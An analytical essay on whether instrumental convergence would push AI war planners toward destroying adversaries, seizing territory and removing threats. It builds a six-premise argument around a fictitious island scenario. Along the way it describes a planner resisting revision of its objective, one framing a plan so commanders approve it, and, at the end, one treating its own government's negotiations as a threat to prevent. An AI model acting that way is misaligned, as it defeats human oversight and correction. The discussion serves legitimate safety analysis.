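# Instrumental convergence and war objectives given to AI planners

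## War objectives, AI planners and the idea of instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals. Philosophers and computer scientists developed the idea to predict how advanced artificial intelligence might behave. They usually illustrate it with harmless-looking tasks, such as playing chess or making paperclips, that would give a capable enough machine a reason to gather resources and resist interference. The same reasoning might apply to war. Armed forces now use AI systems to help write plans, and a plan serves an objective that someone has set in advance, such as holding an island until a given date. If the claim is right, a system that ranks plans only by their chance of achieving that objective may favour plans that go well beyond it by destroying the adversary's capabilities,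 taking territory and resources, and removing whatever threatens the mission.

An AI planner is a system that generates and ranks military courses of action for a stated objective, whether or not it can carry them out. A war objective is the outcome its plans are meant to achieve. Few writers have set out the full argument for instrumental convergence in such planners, so most of its parts come from work on other subjects.

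### Final goals and subgoals

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and a subgoal because it helps with something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gives the example of filing a tax return, which hardly anyone does for its own sake. A musician and a property developer may want quite different things from life, but both file because not filing would cause trouble that interferes with nearly everything else they want.

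The idea is a few years older than his paper. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives" and meant only that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". (The word has misled people. Bostrom objects that it suggests a psychological tug, and nobody feels a drive to file taxes.)

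In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 talk, Omohundro (2009) began with an earlier speaker's remark on the ethics of military robots. That speaker had suggested that some of the audience might rather hear about chess machines. Omohundro answered that a chess robot could do harm too. If someone switches it off, it plays no more chess, so any action that lets this happen scores very low by the robot's own measure. Acquiring more energy, matter and computing time scores well because they would let it play more and better chess. The goal isn't hostile, but nothing in it counts against hurting people in pursuing it. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) later reduced the self-protection half of this argument to one sentence and reported that his nine-year-old nephew could explain it to friends.

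Omohundro also gave a reason to expect capable systems to weigh their options like this. A traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could keep driving in circles, burning fuel and never ending up better off. An agent that avoids all such losses acts as if it were maximising the expected value of a single score, which economists call a utility function. Omohundro thought that competition and self-improvement would push AI systems towards that condition. Bostrom gives this argument less weight, because an agent loses little by keeping inconsistent preferences if it does not expect to meet anyone able to exploit them. His reply is probably weaker in war, where the opponent is looking for things to exploit, though inconsistent preferences are a less obvious target than an unguarded flank.

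What Bostrom added was a general statement. Write *G* for a final goal and *X* for a candidate subgoal. Then *X* is convergent if

P(*G* achieved, if the agent attains *X*) > P(*G* achieved, if it does not)

for a wide range of goals *G* and a wide range of situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue *X*. The inequality alone doesn't get that far. Paying a second accountant to check the tax return would lower the risk of trouble a little more, and few people do it, because the money does more good elsewhere. Whether an agent goes after something useful also depends on what it costs, what else the agent cares about and what it is able to do. For a war planner those conditions have to become premises of their own, and the full argument needs six.

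Bostrom lists five convergent subgoals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resource acquisition. Removing threats is not on the list, but he writes in his conclusion that even an agent whose goal is to compute digits of pi would often have reason "to eliminate potential threats to itself and its goal system". He doesn't list destroying an adversary's capabilities as a separate subgoal either, but it can be inferred from removing threats when the main threat is an army.

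The boldest claims in Bostrom's paper, such as unlimited resource acquisition, concern an agent that faces no serious rival. Where agents of similar power compete, he says, strategic considerations complicate an agent's instrumental reasons in ways nobody yet fully understands, and acquiring more may not help it. This caveat matters more for war than for any of his own examples, because a war planner nearly always faces a rival and so begins in the situation he was least sure about.

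### Wiener's war game

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) warned about machines and war objectives almost half a century before both papers. His article in *Science*, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, starts with programs that played checkers. The simplest kind put a numerical weight on things like pieces gained and freedom of movement, then made the move with the highest total. A learning program also reviewed records of past games and changed the weights to fit the games that had ended in wins. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who had written it.

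Wiener thought it quite possible that learning machines would come to control the button in a push-button war. They could not learn from real wars, because fighting enough wars to train them would probably wipe out humanity, and the weapons would change in the meantime. They would have to train on war games, as officers do. Wiener warned that if the rules for victory in the game do not match what the country actually wants, the machine will more than likely find a policy that wins "a nominal victory on points" and sacrifices everything its owners care about, including national survival.

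The mechanism does not require malice or great intelligence. The machine adjusts to whatever the rules score, and a loss that the rules leave out does not lower its score. In Wiener's civilian example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity makes so many unsalable bottles that its owner goes bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener did not think an off switch solved the problem, because a machine that works faster than its operators can follow may have done the damage before they know there is a reason to stop it. He therefore advised being "quite sure" that the purpose put into the machine is the one its users really want.

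Wiener's article explains why a machine might accept terrible losses in exchange for points, but it doesn't discuss subgoals or specify which losses to expect. Instrumental convergence offers a partial answer. We can expect damage from gathering resources and removing obstacles, since both help with almost any scoring rule.

### How armed forces state objectives

Armed forces write their objectives in layers, which affects how closely a military order resembles Wiener's rules for victory. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) puts the end state at the top, a political statement of the conditions for an acceptable conclusion. The directing political authority supplies it, for NATO most likely the North Atlantic Council, in which the member states sit. Strategic objectives come next, some military and some for diplomacy, information or economic pressure. Below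 them are operational objectives for the joint force, then the "decisive conditions" that give a commander a marked advantage, then the actions meant to produce those conditions. American planning has a similar structure. According to the *JP 5-0 Executive Summary*, a digest of US joint planning doctrine, planning gives the President and the Secretary of Defense options, and at the level below turns national guidance into activities that attain the military end state.

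A plan also needs termination criteria, the conditions for ending the operation. NATO notes that these usually include terms both sides accept, and that reaching them takes political action as well as force. For an island under threat of invasion, the political aim might be that its people keep their own government. The military end state might be that the island is in friendly hands and the invasion fleet has gone home, and the termination criteria might include a signed ceasefire. An order to hold the island until the first of June leaves out most of these aims and conditions.

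This layering already consists of final goals and subgoals, which makes a planner's proposals easy to misread. NATO defines an objective as a clear and attainable goal for an operation, and its two concrete examples are seizing a terrain feature and neutralising an adversary's force or capability. Taking ground and destroying capabilities are therefore ordinary military goals, and a human staff might well recommend them too. An AI planner has not gone wrong merely by recommending them. Anyone arguing from instrumental convergence has to show that the planner would recommend more of them than the political aim calls for.

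Under the doctrine, planners should identify the adversary's centre of gravity, meaning the main source of its strength, freedom of action or will to fight. They may then attack it directly, or take an indirect approach by isolating or bypassing it. The doctrine does not treat destruction as the default. Military objectives should normally refer to an effect on some audience's behaviour, which planners can sometimes achieve with little destruction.

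The biggest difference from the agents in Bostrom's paper is that people are supposed to revise a war objective. NATO tells commanders to keep checking whether the end state and termination criteria are still valid and attainable, and a change in political objectives always means adjusting the plan or writing a new one. Bostrom lists keeping one's final goals unchanged among the convergent subgoals, so an agent that treated "hold the island" as a final goal would have a reason to resist the correction that the doctrine requires.

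### What AI planners do in 2026

A military staff analyses the mission, develops several courses of action, tests them (partly by wargaming) and compares them. The commander then chooses one. The AI systems in use in late 2026 work mainly on the staff's part of this process.

Thunderforge, a programme of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which brings in commercial technology, comes closest to the definition of an AI planner. It supplies AI agents for planning and simulation to the US Pacific and European commands. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of an item in the trade outlet Breaking Defense, reports that agents can build a simulation scenario in hours, a task that used to take specialists weeks of coding. According to the summary, planning teams in an independent test finished mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with output at least as good. The summary does not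 name the testing organisation, and the same 36% is the selling point of Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page for the contractor's e-book, so the figure is best read as a vendor's claim. Even if accurate, the reported results cover only the speed and quality of staff work, not which plans the agents favour.

The Maven Smart System, built by Palantir, is far bigger and better documented. It combines intelligence and other data streams for commanders and speeds up targeting. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that Pentagon officials said in September that Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 after the start of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets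 in 38 days. An official quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) said it had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems. The Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands in October, according to *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026). NATO declared its own version fully operational in August after tests across its operational headquarters, according to *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026).

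Newer tools also propose targets. Tucker (2026) describes one such project in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* and notes continuing concern about the power and governance of software agents.

Formally, political leaders set the end state and the commander picks the course of action, while officials present the AI as a way to help people choose better and faster. Whether human judgement keeps up in practice is disputed. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting may outrun people's ability to check it. The Iran figures work out at about 340 targets a day, or one every four minutes. That average doesn't settle the dispute, since many people can review targets in parallel and spend longer than four minutes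 on each, but it shows why Wiener's worry about speed has come back. Approval procedures and rules of engagement affect what a planner could get done, which is a separate question from what it would recommend.

The planning and option-writing parts of these systems rely largely on language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text and then adjusted to follow instructions. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through Maven during Epic Fury. "Agents" here are usually language models connected to other software, such as databases and simulations.

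Wiener's checkers program had a built-in score, whereas a language model receives the commander's objective as text, along with any other instructions. It has also learned about law, escalation and how wars go from its training. It may or may not choose plans the way a maximiser would. Connecting it to a simulation that grades each course of action would make it more like Wiener's program, because the grade can serve as the score.

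### When war is the subgoal

In *Military AI as a Convergent Goal of Self-Improving AI* (2018), Turchin and Denkenberger made a similar-sounding argument that runs in the opposite direction. They argued that an AI with peaceful goals would come to seek military power if it needed to exist for a long time, or if its goals were unbounded or reached across the whole Earth. Such an AI would have rivals, including its own makers, nation states, other research teams and other AIs, and so would have reason to acquire the means of beating them. They use "military" broadly, for any instrument that can kill an opponent, or change the opponent's will, without negotiation. The argument applies even to a benevolent AI, which would need to be able to reach everyone alive to protect them from other AIs.

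The claim that an AI will arm itself excludes systems with small, bounded goals, except under competition. Turchin and Denkenberger hold that a mind with any final goals must then take on military goals for a while or lose. This overlooks agents that trade, rely on a stronger party for protection or are not worth attacking. They partly concede this when they say that an AI with no aim of world domination will probably have little effect on events and can be neglected. Their argument is therefore partly about which AIs would end up mattering, not just what a given AI has reason to do.

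Users who give an AI planner a war objective have already told it to plan for the use of arms and named the adversary, so nobody has to show that it would turn to force. How far its plans would go still has to be shown. The planner need not be superintelligent or have any stake in its own survival. Its objective may also be limited in scope and time, in which case it would not meet the main condition that Turchin and Denkenberger set.

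The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz distinguished wars for limited aims, which try to change the enemy's will, from wars that try to crush the enemy completely. Turchin and Denkenberger think the two converge, because threatening an opponent's existence is the most powerful way to change its will. This seems too strong as a description of what states do. Nuclear-armed states have fought many limited wars since 1945 without using their most powerful weapons, because weaker pressure can usually achieve the aim with fewer harmful consequences. But a planner that ranks plans only by their chance of success would not be restrained by those consequences, because it would not take them into account.

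## The argument in six premises

Suppose a country, Blue, owns an island close to its larger rival, Red. Blue is at war and orders an AI planner to keep the island under Blue's control through day 90. A plan scores 1 if Blue still holds the island then and 0 otherwise. The planner can choose from four plans, and each one after the first includes everything in the plan before it.

| Plan | What it adds | Chance of holding the island | Gain over the previous plan |
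|---|---|---|---|
| A | Defends the island only | 0.80 | |
| B | Destroys the missile bases on Red's mainland | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| C | Seizes a port in a neutral country | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| D | Strikes Red's national command and arms industry | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The numbers are fictitious and serve only to show the structure of the argument. Because the score is either 1 or 0, a plan's expected score equals its chance of success: for D, 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 0 = 0.97. An optimizer is a system that chooses the plan with the highest expected score, so it picks D. Having already decided to attack a neutral country, it bombs Red's capital for the last 0.03. (A commander could describe the same step as halving the risk of losing the island, from 6% to 3%, which sounds like a better reason.)

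The additions match the three subgoals. Plan B destroys the adversary's capabilities, and Plan C acquires territory and resources. Plan D removes threats to the mission, because Red's leaders could order another invasion and Red's factories could equip one. The score does not include deaths, the loss of Blue's fleet or the fall of the island on day 91.

### The premises and the conclusion

One example with convenient numbers shows little about war objectives in general. The general claim needs six premises:

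1. Usefulness premise: destroying the adversary's capabilities, acquiring territory and resources, and removing threats to the mission raise the chance of achieving most war objectives.
2. Single-objective premise: nothing outside the stated objective counts when the planner ranks plans.
3. No-stopping-point premise: some more ambitious plan, meaning one with more of the three subgoals in it, always scores higher than the modest one.
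4. Freedom-of-action premise: the planner can carry out the plans that serve the subgoals, or get others to carry them out.
5. Net-gain premise: the reactions of the adversary and third parties do not cancel the benefit.
6. Optimizer premise: the system really does choose as an optimizer would.

Conclusion: for most war objectives, the planner will choose plans that contain the three subgoals.

This argument is a reconstruction, and it is easy to confuse with the six-premise argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). Carlsmith's argument starts from the claim that powerful AI agents will be feasible to build by 2070 and ends with some of them disempowering everyone. The war argument has a much narrower conclusion, and its planner may be doing exactly what its users asked.

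### What each premise contributes

Without the usefulness premise, an optimizer still picks the highest-scoring plan, but nobody can say in advance what that plan will contain. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing new technology would only delay the delivery. Some military orders also leave little time for such steps. If the order is to get embassy staff out of a city by midnight, seizing a port would use up most of the available time.

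Even where the premise is true, it concerns only a plan with the subgoals versus the same plan without them, whereas an optimizer compares all the plans it has. Blue might also have a plan N, in which it defends the island and offers Red a treaty on fishing and shipping, with a 0.98 chance of success. The optimizer would then pick N, although destroying the missile bases would still improve on plan A. Blue can't combine N with D, because Red is unlikely to sign a treaty with a country that is bombing its capital. The four original plans hide this kind of conflict because they nest inside each other, but most real choices involve trade-offs in which one action closes off possibilities that another leaves open, as Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*

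The single-objective premise explains why the planner would not hold back from a plan that most people would find appalling. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) has no doubt that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. A planner that gave even modest weight to such things might not choose D. Deducting 0.05 for the harm of bombing a capital would bring D to 0.92, behind C.

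Like the machine in Wiener's war game, the planner can cause harm without having harm as an objective. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, wrote that a system optimising a function of *n* variables, when its objective depends on only *k* of them, will often set the rest to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. In the island example *k* is 1, since the score depends only on who holds the island. The variables left out include the neutral country's sovereignty and the survival of Red's government, and D sacrifices both for a better chance of holding the island.

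In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a person who values several things that compete for limited resources, and a machine whose objective covers only some of them. They give necessary and sufficient conditions under which optimising any such objective indefinitely drives the person's overall utility arbitrarily low. They also show that outcomes can be better when the person can update the objective over time, which is roughly what NATO doctrine asks commanders to do.

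A planner given a single objective may still have others. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible. He then asked whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. A chat reply is weak evidence of how a planning system would rank courses of action, but it shows that a language model can bring considerations to a task that the instruction left out.

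For the no-stopping-point premise, the closest published parallel to the island example is in *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's transcript of a talk at Google by its executive director, Nate Soares. Soares uses the scene in the film *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. He gives the broom a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty, so extra water earns nothing. Yet a broom that is 99.9% sure the cauldron is full, and has resources to spare, will look for ways to raise that probability, because there might be a leak or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. Soares traces the problem to maximising an expectation, which turns a limited task into an open-ended one.

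Bostrom makes the same point about an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep recounting them and acquiring resources for further checks, as long as it had nothing better to do and the checks didn't use up anything it valued. His example of a superintelligence that cares only about what happens in one small region of space is closer to war. Such an agent would still have reason to gather resources from far outside the region, partly to build ever stronger defences around it. The island planner is in much the same position, except that it also has to deal with Red.

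If the no-stopping-point premise is false, the planner may stop partway. If destroying the missile bases made the island perfectly safe, for example, plan B would score 1.00, and C and D could not beat it. Thresholds, deadlines or the drawbacks of further action might also create a stopping point in a real war. The word "always" also makes the premise hard to satisfy. A list of four plans has a last one, so for the premise to hold, someone must keep finding further plans, such as a plan E that occupies Red's coast, and then a plan F. The premise also requires that no treaty like plan N scores highest.

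The argument needs the freedom-of-action premise to get from the planner's ranking to what actually happens. If the planner only writes plans, it can rank D first and the commander can still choose A, so the argument predicts only what the planner recommends. That recommendation may also change if the system scores the consequences of recommending a plan rather than those of carrying it out. Suppose the commander always approves B, but approves D only half the time and otherwise falls back on A. Recommending D then scores 0.5 × 0.97 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.885, slightly less than the 0.90 for recommending B. Such a planner has a reason to recommend B, and also a reason to make D sound more acceptable, because recommending D scores higher once its chance of approval exceeds about 59%.

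The table's 0.97 chance of holding the island with plan D has to account for whatever Red, its allies and the neutral country do in response. Anyone who writes down that figure has therefore already assumed the net-gain premise, that these responses don't cancel the gain. If retaliation brought D down to 0.85, the optimizer would choose C even if it had no scruples. Gallow would find a billionaire's wealth useful but not worth the time and the risk of failure. Similarly, owning the neutral port could be useful to Blue even if fighting for it is a mistake.

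The remaining premise is that the system is an optimizer. A system could have every reason to choose D and still choose B, for instance because engineers trained it to imitate staff officers, who usually choose B. Omohundro expected capable systems to become optimizers because others could exploit any inconsistency in their preferences. Tarsney assumes in his proofs that agents maximise expected utility, but calls this "undeniably a substantive assumption" and is sceptical of arguments like Omohundro's.

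*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that convergence scenarios tend to picture an intelligent agent as a unitary optimizer with one overriding goal. It argues that having many values keeps intelligence adaptive in an unpredictable world, so a superintelligence would have no reason to eliminate that plurality. This counts against both the optimizer premise and the single-objective premise. The objection is weaker against a war planner that engineers have deliberately connected to a scoring simulation, because such a system could have only one score even if that made it worse at planning.

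Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, help clarify how much follows if a planner really is an optimizer. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes regardless of the means, as the island order does. They prove that, under certain conditions, virtually any fixed objective of this kind leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, which they define, roughly, as a result worse than an agent would get if it knew nothing about its surroundings or its designer's wishes. In their model, random or simple behaviour is safe, and limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable results. So a planner that could come up with only plans A and B might serve Blue quite well, while a more inventive one would find D.

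In the model of Marklund and colleagues, the designer could avoid catastrophe by describing the true preferences better, but this would take an impractically large amount of information. An order of a hundred characters, at eight bits each, contains at most 800 bits. A language model also has whatever it learned about human preferences in training, which should count as further information from the designer. Marklund and colleagues still maintain that their results apply to any objective that current industrial methods produce. The proof assumes that the agent is a very capable optimizer, so it is not evidence that today's systems behave like one.

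### Three strengths of conclusion

"AI planners will seek to destroy the enemy" could mean three things. The weakest claim is that the three subgoals would help with most war objectives. A stronger claim is that the planner would pursue them to some degree. The strongest is that it would pursue them without limit, for as long as more destruction or territory could raise its score. Bostrom makes claims of all three strengths. He writes that convergent subgoals "increase the chances" of achieving a goal, that a wide range of agents would care about their own survival "to some degree", and that a superintelligence without rivals would have reason for "unlimited resource acquisition".

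In the island example, the weakest claim is that B has a better chance than A. The claim that the planner would pursue the subgoals to some degree means that it would choose at least B. The strongest claim is that the planner would go beyond D and occupy Red's coast if this raised the chance from 0.97 to 0.98.

These claims need different premises. The usefulness premise is enough for the weakest, together with the net-gain premise if "help" means help after everyone has reacted. The claim that the planner would pursue the subgoals to some degree also needs the optimizer and freedom-of-action premises and some version of the single-objective premise. A mild version is enough, since a planner that cared about Red's civilians might still destroy remote missile bases if that concern did not outweigh a gain of 0.10. The no-stopping-point premise isn't needed for this claim, because one step up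 from A is sufficient. Only the strongest claim requires all six premises in full.

The six-premise argument concludes that the planner will choose plans containing the three subgoals. This conclusion is too weak to predict a war without limits, but it is stronger than necessary to predict some destruction, for which two of the premises could be weaker.

Carlsmith addresses the gap between the weakest claim and the others in a 2025 essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* He thinks that writers, himself included, have too often assumed that an AI with some incentive to seek power will seek it. Whether it does depends on how its best way of seizing power compares with its best alternative, given the chance of success, what it would have to do along the way, how bad failure would be and how satisfied it would be without the power. Carlsmith suggests that the older literature could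 skip most of this because it imagined a superintelligence able to take over the world easily and by many routes. For such an agent, even a slight benefit from extra power can make seizing it the better option. A war planner requires the full comparison because its side may lose.

His framework concerns an AI that goes rogue, but much of it also applies to plan D, even though that plan may reach the commander through the proper channels. The single-objective premise means that the planner has no other goal to limit how it pursues its objective, and the no-stopping-point premise means that a modest plan never fully satisfies that objective.

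Benson-Tilsen and Soares defend the strongest conclusion. In a paper quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *From the MIRI Blog*, they argue that, under very general assumptions, intelligent rational agents "will tend to seize all available resources". Thorstad argues against such claims, using a distinction similar to the three strengths. Tarsney also has three grades of instrumental convergence, but his grades measure how likely an agent with randomly chosen goals is to prefer the option that gives it more power. An agent could be certain to prefer more power in his sense and still want only a little more.

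### Eckersley's conjecture

*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) makes a general argument close to the war argument. It starts from results in ethics according to which no complete ranking of possible populations satisfies several strong moral intuitions at once. It concludes that machines making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have an objective function in the strict mathematical sense, and it lists autonomous weapons first among such machines.

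From there Eckersley proposes what he calls the totalitarian convergence conjecture. It holds that powerful agents will adopt subgoals to "disable or dis-empower other agents" in all or almost all cases, if their objectives are mathematically certain, monotonically increasing and open-ended. He doesn't prove it. His main reason is that some other agent will probably act against whatever specific outcome an agent wants, so it may be rational to take away the others' power to act. This is easy to accept in the war case, where Red is already trying to take the island. He adds that totalitarian politics has often rested on claims to moral certainty.

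The island order is a certain objective because it settles how any two outcomes compare. Any outcome in which Blue holds the island on day 90 beats any outcome in which it doesn't, and two outcomes of the same kind are exactly equal. The planner's uncertainty about whether plan A will work concerns the world, not the objective. The government that gave the order is probably much less certain about what it wants. It may not know whether it would rather keep the island after a strike on Red's capital or lose it in a war that stayed small.

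"Monotonically increasing" means that more of whatever the objective measures never counts for less. On a strict reading, more must always count for more. The island order fails this stricter test because its score jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there, so holding the island with a thousand soldiers to spare earns nothing extra. The order also isn't open-ended, because it has a final day and a maximum score. Other war objectives come closer to meeting the two conditions. An order to destroy as much of Red's army as possible rewards every additional tank destroyed, though only until Red has no army left. An order to keep the region secure, with no end date, never expires.

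Maximising an expected score brings back much of what the island order lacks, because although the outcome can't be better than 1, the chance of reaching it can nearly always go up, and every increase raises the expected score. Eckersley knows this argument from Bostrom and thinks the problem is probably easy to avoid when goals are bounded. One could round the estimated chance of success, or subtract a small penalty for additional actions or resources. Rounding would work for the broom, which is already at 99.9%, but war plans seldom come so close to certainty. With the island figures rounded to the nearest tenth, A scores 0.8, B and C score 0.9, and D scores 1.0, so the optimizer still picks D.

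The conjecture also covers agents that the war argument does not. "Other agents" includes neutral countries, allies and Blue's own government, which might trade the island for peace on day 60. For a planner whose only objective is to hold the island, a president willing to negotiate is a threat to the mission, and none of plans A to D deals with that threat. The conjecture does not mention territory or resources, so seizing the port fits it only if the port helps to disable another agent.

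Eckersley proposes making the machine uncertain about the objective itself. It could treat some pairs of outcomes as impossible to rank, or assign probabilities to which is better, and ask for human supervision when no option is clearly best. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, likewise proposes replacing the "standard model" of AI, in which the objective is fixed and known, with one in which the machine is uncertain about the true objective. For a military staff, asking for supervision would mean going back to the commander to ask whether the island is worth a strike on the capital.

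A second conjecture predicts that agents with uncertain objectives will leave others with their power to act, unless those others are likely to threaten a wide range of objectives. Red's missile bases plausibly threaten much of what Blue might turn out to want, but the neutral country with the port does not. An uncertain planner might therefore still recommend plan B, but it would have to ask about plan C.

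## How the three subgoals serve different war aims

In the island example, each of the three subgoals raises Blue's chance of success only because of the invented figures. The usefulness premise covers most war objectives, so supporting it requires explaining why each subgoal should help and when that explanation fails. Long before anyone worried about AI, military theorists had given such an explanation for two of the subgoals, destroying the adversary's capabilities and taking territory.

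### The adversary's capabilities

Clausewitz, in *On War*, defines war as "an act of violence to compel the enemy to fulfil our will". (The English is J. J. Graham's, from 1873. A website that hosts this version of Clausewitz calls it long obsolete, names Howard and Paret's translation as the standard one, and recommends Jolles's of 1943 for accuracy.)

In his opening chapter, he argues from the definition that an enemy gives way only when holding out looks worse than the sacrifice the other side demands. The bad position must also look lasting, or the enemy will wait for his luck to turn. Disarming the enemy meets both conditions best. It is also a defensive measure, because until one side has disarmed the other, it has to fear being disarmed itself. Both sides can reason this way, so each pushes the other towards the extreme.

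Clausewitz writes in his second chapter that political objects vary a great deal, but that if one keeps to the pure concept of war, "in every case all depends on our overthrowing the enemy". A government that wants a province and one that wants a trade concession both have to overcome the enemy's ability to refuse. This is in effect an instrumental convergence argument, with disarming the enemy as the convergent subgoal. It also explains why the subgoal helps, which Bostrom's inequality does not.

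Clausewitz then splits the enemy's resistance into armed forces, country and will. The victor must reduce the forces until they can't carry on the war, which may fall well short of killing everyone in them. He must conquer the country, because the enemy could raise a new army there. Even then the war is not over until the enemy's government and allies sign a peace or its people submit, since an occupied country can rise again or get help from outside. Forces and country correspond to two of the planner's three subgoals, but will has no counterpart among them. A planner can remove a hostile government as a threat, but that is different from getting it to agree to peace.

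Clausewitz did not think real wars usually go this far. Opponents know something about each other before the fighting starts, so each can judge what the other will actually do instead of preparing for the worst it could do. A country's fortresses, population and allies cannot all come into action at once, so a war isn't a single blow. And the loser may see defeat as a temporary evil that later politics can repair. Total disarmament is therefore "rarely attained in practice and is not a condition necessary to peace". If the pure theory described real wars, no weak state would fight a much stronger one.

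In his account, most wars end because success comes to look improbable or to require too much sacrifice. The value of the political object determines how much a state should sacrifice for it, and for how long. Once the sacrifice exceeds that value, the government must give up the object and make peace.

An optimizer with the island order would take account of the improbability of success but not of Blue's losses. If plan D meant losing half of Blue's fleet, a government reasoning as Clausewitz describes would ask whether the island was worth it, but the planner's ranking would stay the same. Red's losses do affect the score, because Red may call off the invasion if they grow too large. So the planner could model very well why Red would stop fighting and still have no reason to recommend stopping because of Blue's losses.

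Aims also differ in how much destruction they require. If Red has forty landing ships and needs thirty to carry enough troops, sinking eleven stops the invasion. Sinking more adds little unless Red can build replacements in time. Clausewitz similarly argues that a defender has to destroy only enough to make the attacker give up, and that this succeeds more easily than conquest because it is a smaller task. Even in a battle, destruction may be unnecessary. A battalion ordered to clear a bridge has succeeded if a show of force makes the defenders leave.

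Trying to destroy the enemy's forces can also lower the chance of success. The destruction of Austria's army would certainly have helped Frederick the Great in the Seven Years' War, but he never had the strength to overthrow Austria, and Clausewitz thinks that trying would have ruined him. Frederick conserved his own army until his enemies found that the war required far more from them than they had expected, and they made peace.

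PBS's *As officials again say Iran war could soon end* reported that American and Israeli strikes in the 2026 war against Iran had, by most accounts, significantly degraded Iran's military and killed scores of senior leaders, but had not necessarily achieved all of President Trump's strategic aims. The report does not suggest that an AI system chose the strategy, but the case still bears on the usefulness premise, which is about what destruction achieves, regardless of who recommends it.

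### Territory and resources

Clausewitz argued for conquering the enemy's country because the enemy could otherwise raise a new army there. On this reasoning, taking territory is a way to destroy the enemy's capabilities more permanently. Defeating the army also leaves provinces undefended, and losing them reduces the enemy's supply of new soldiers.

Ground can also bring weapons within range, as in 1944, when American forces captured the Mariana Islands and airfields there put Japan's cities within reach of B-29 bombers. It can also be used to bargain. Clausewitz says that when an enemy fears a decisive battle, taking a weakly defended province may bring peace sooner than defeating his army.

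Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, adds a reason to acquire resources early: a system can then use them for longer and keep them from others. The second benefit applies well to war, since Red can't use a port that Blue holds. But Omohundro lists trade first among the ways to get what others own, before manipulation, theft, domination and murder. Blue might lease the neutral port. The port would be equally useful leased or seized, so its usefulness can't explain why plan C seizes it. To choose seizure, the planner would also have to estimate that it was quicker or more certain than asking.

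Conquest fails as a subgoal when the enemy can keep fighting without the land. Clausewitz points out that an army may retreat to the far side of a country, or leave it altogether, before it has suffered much. The invader then holds most of the country but still faces an intact army. Clausewitz had seen something like this in 1812, when he served with the Russians. Napoleon occupied Moscow for five weeks, waiting for a peace offer that never came, and lost most of his remaining army on the way home.

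A time limit also gives Blue less reason to seize territory. A captured arms factory is unlikely to produce anything useful to Blue by day 90, and soldiers who garrison the port can't defend the island. If the order had no end date, Blue would have years to benefit from its conquests.

Resources for Blue also differ from resources for the planner. In Omohundro's argument, the agent acquires things for itself. A war planner gains from the port only because Blue's forces will use it to defend the island. The planner would have a separate reason to acquire computing time or data links if these improved its plans. *Relying on the Kindness of Machines?* (Eshelman and Derrick, 2015), published in an American military journal, applies Omohundro's list to defence. In its example of resource acquisition, an artificial agent manipulates financial markets to pay for satellite bandwidth for its own use.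 The agent would be following the same subgoal as a planner that seizes territory, but without any visible troop movements.

### Threats to the mission

Three things can threaten a mission. The enemy can act against it, the planner can stop working because someone destroys its servers or cuts its data links, and the planner's own side can recall the mission or change its aim. The last is a threat only in the sense that the original order would go unfulfilled.

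The island figures make it possible to compare them. Suppose that under plan A Red has an 18% chance of taking the island. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance of losing it through a breakdown and a 1% chance that Blue's government gives it up in negotiations. If these risks are independent, the chance that Blue still holds the island on day 90 is

0.82 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.80.

Plan D cuts Red's chance to 1%, which gives

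0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.97.

At that point, Blue's own government is as great a risk to the mission as Red. Preventing the government from negotiating would raise the score to 0.98, as would eliminating the remaining danger from Red. As a planner reduces the threat from the enemy, the planner's own government accounts for a larger share of the remaining risk.

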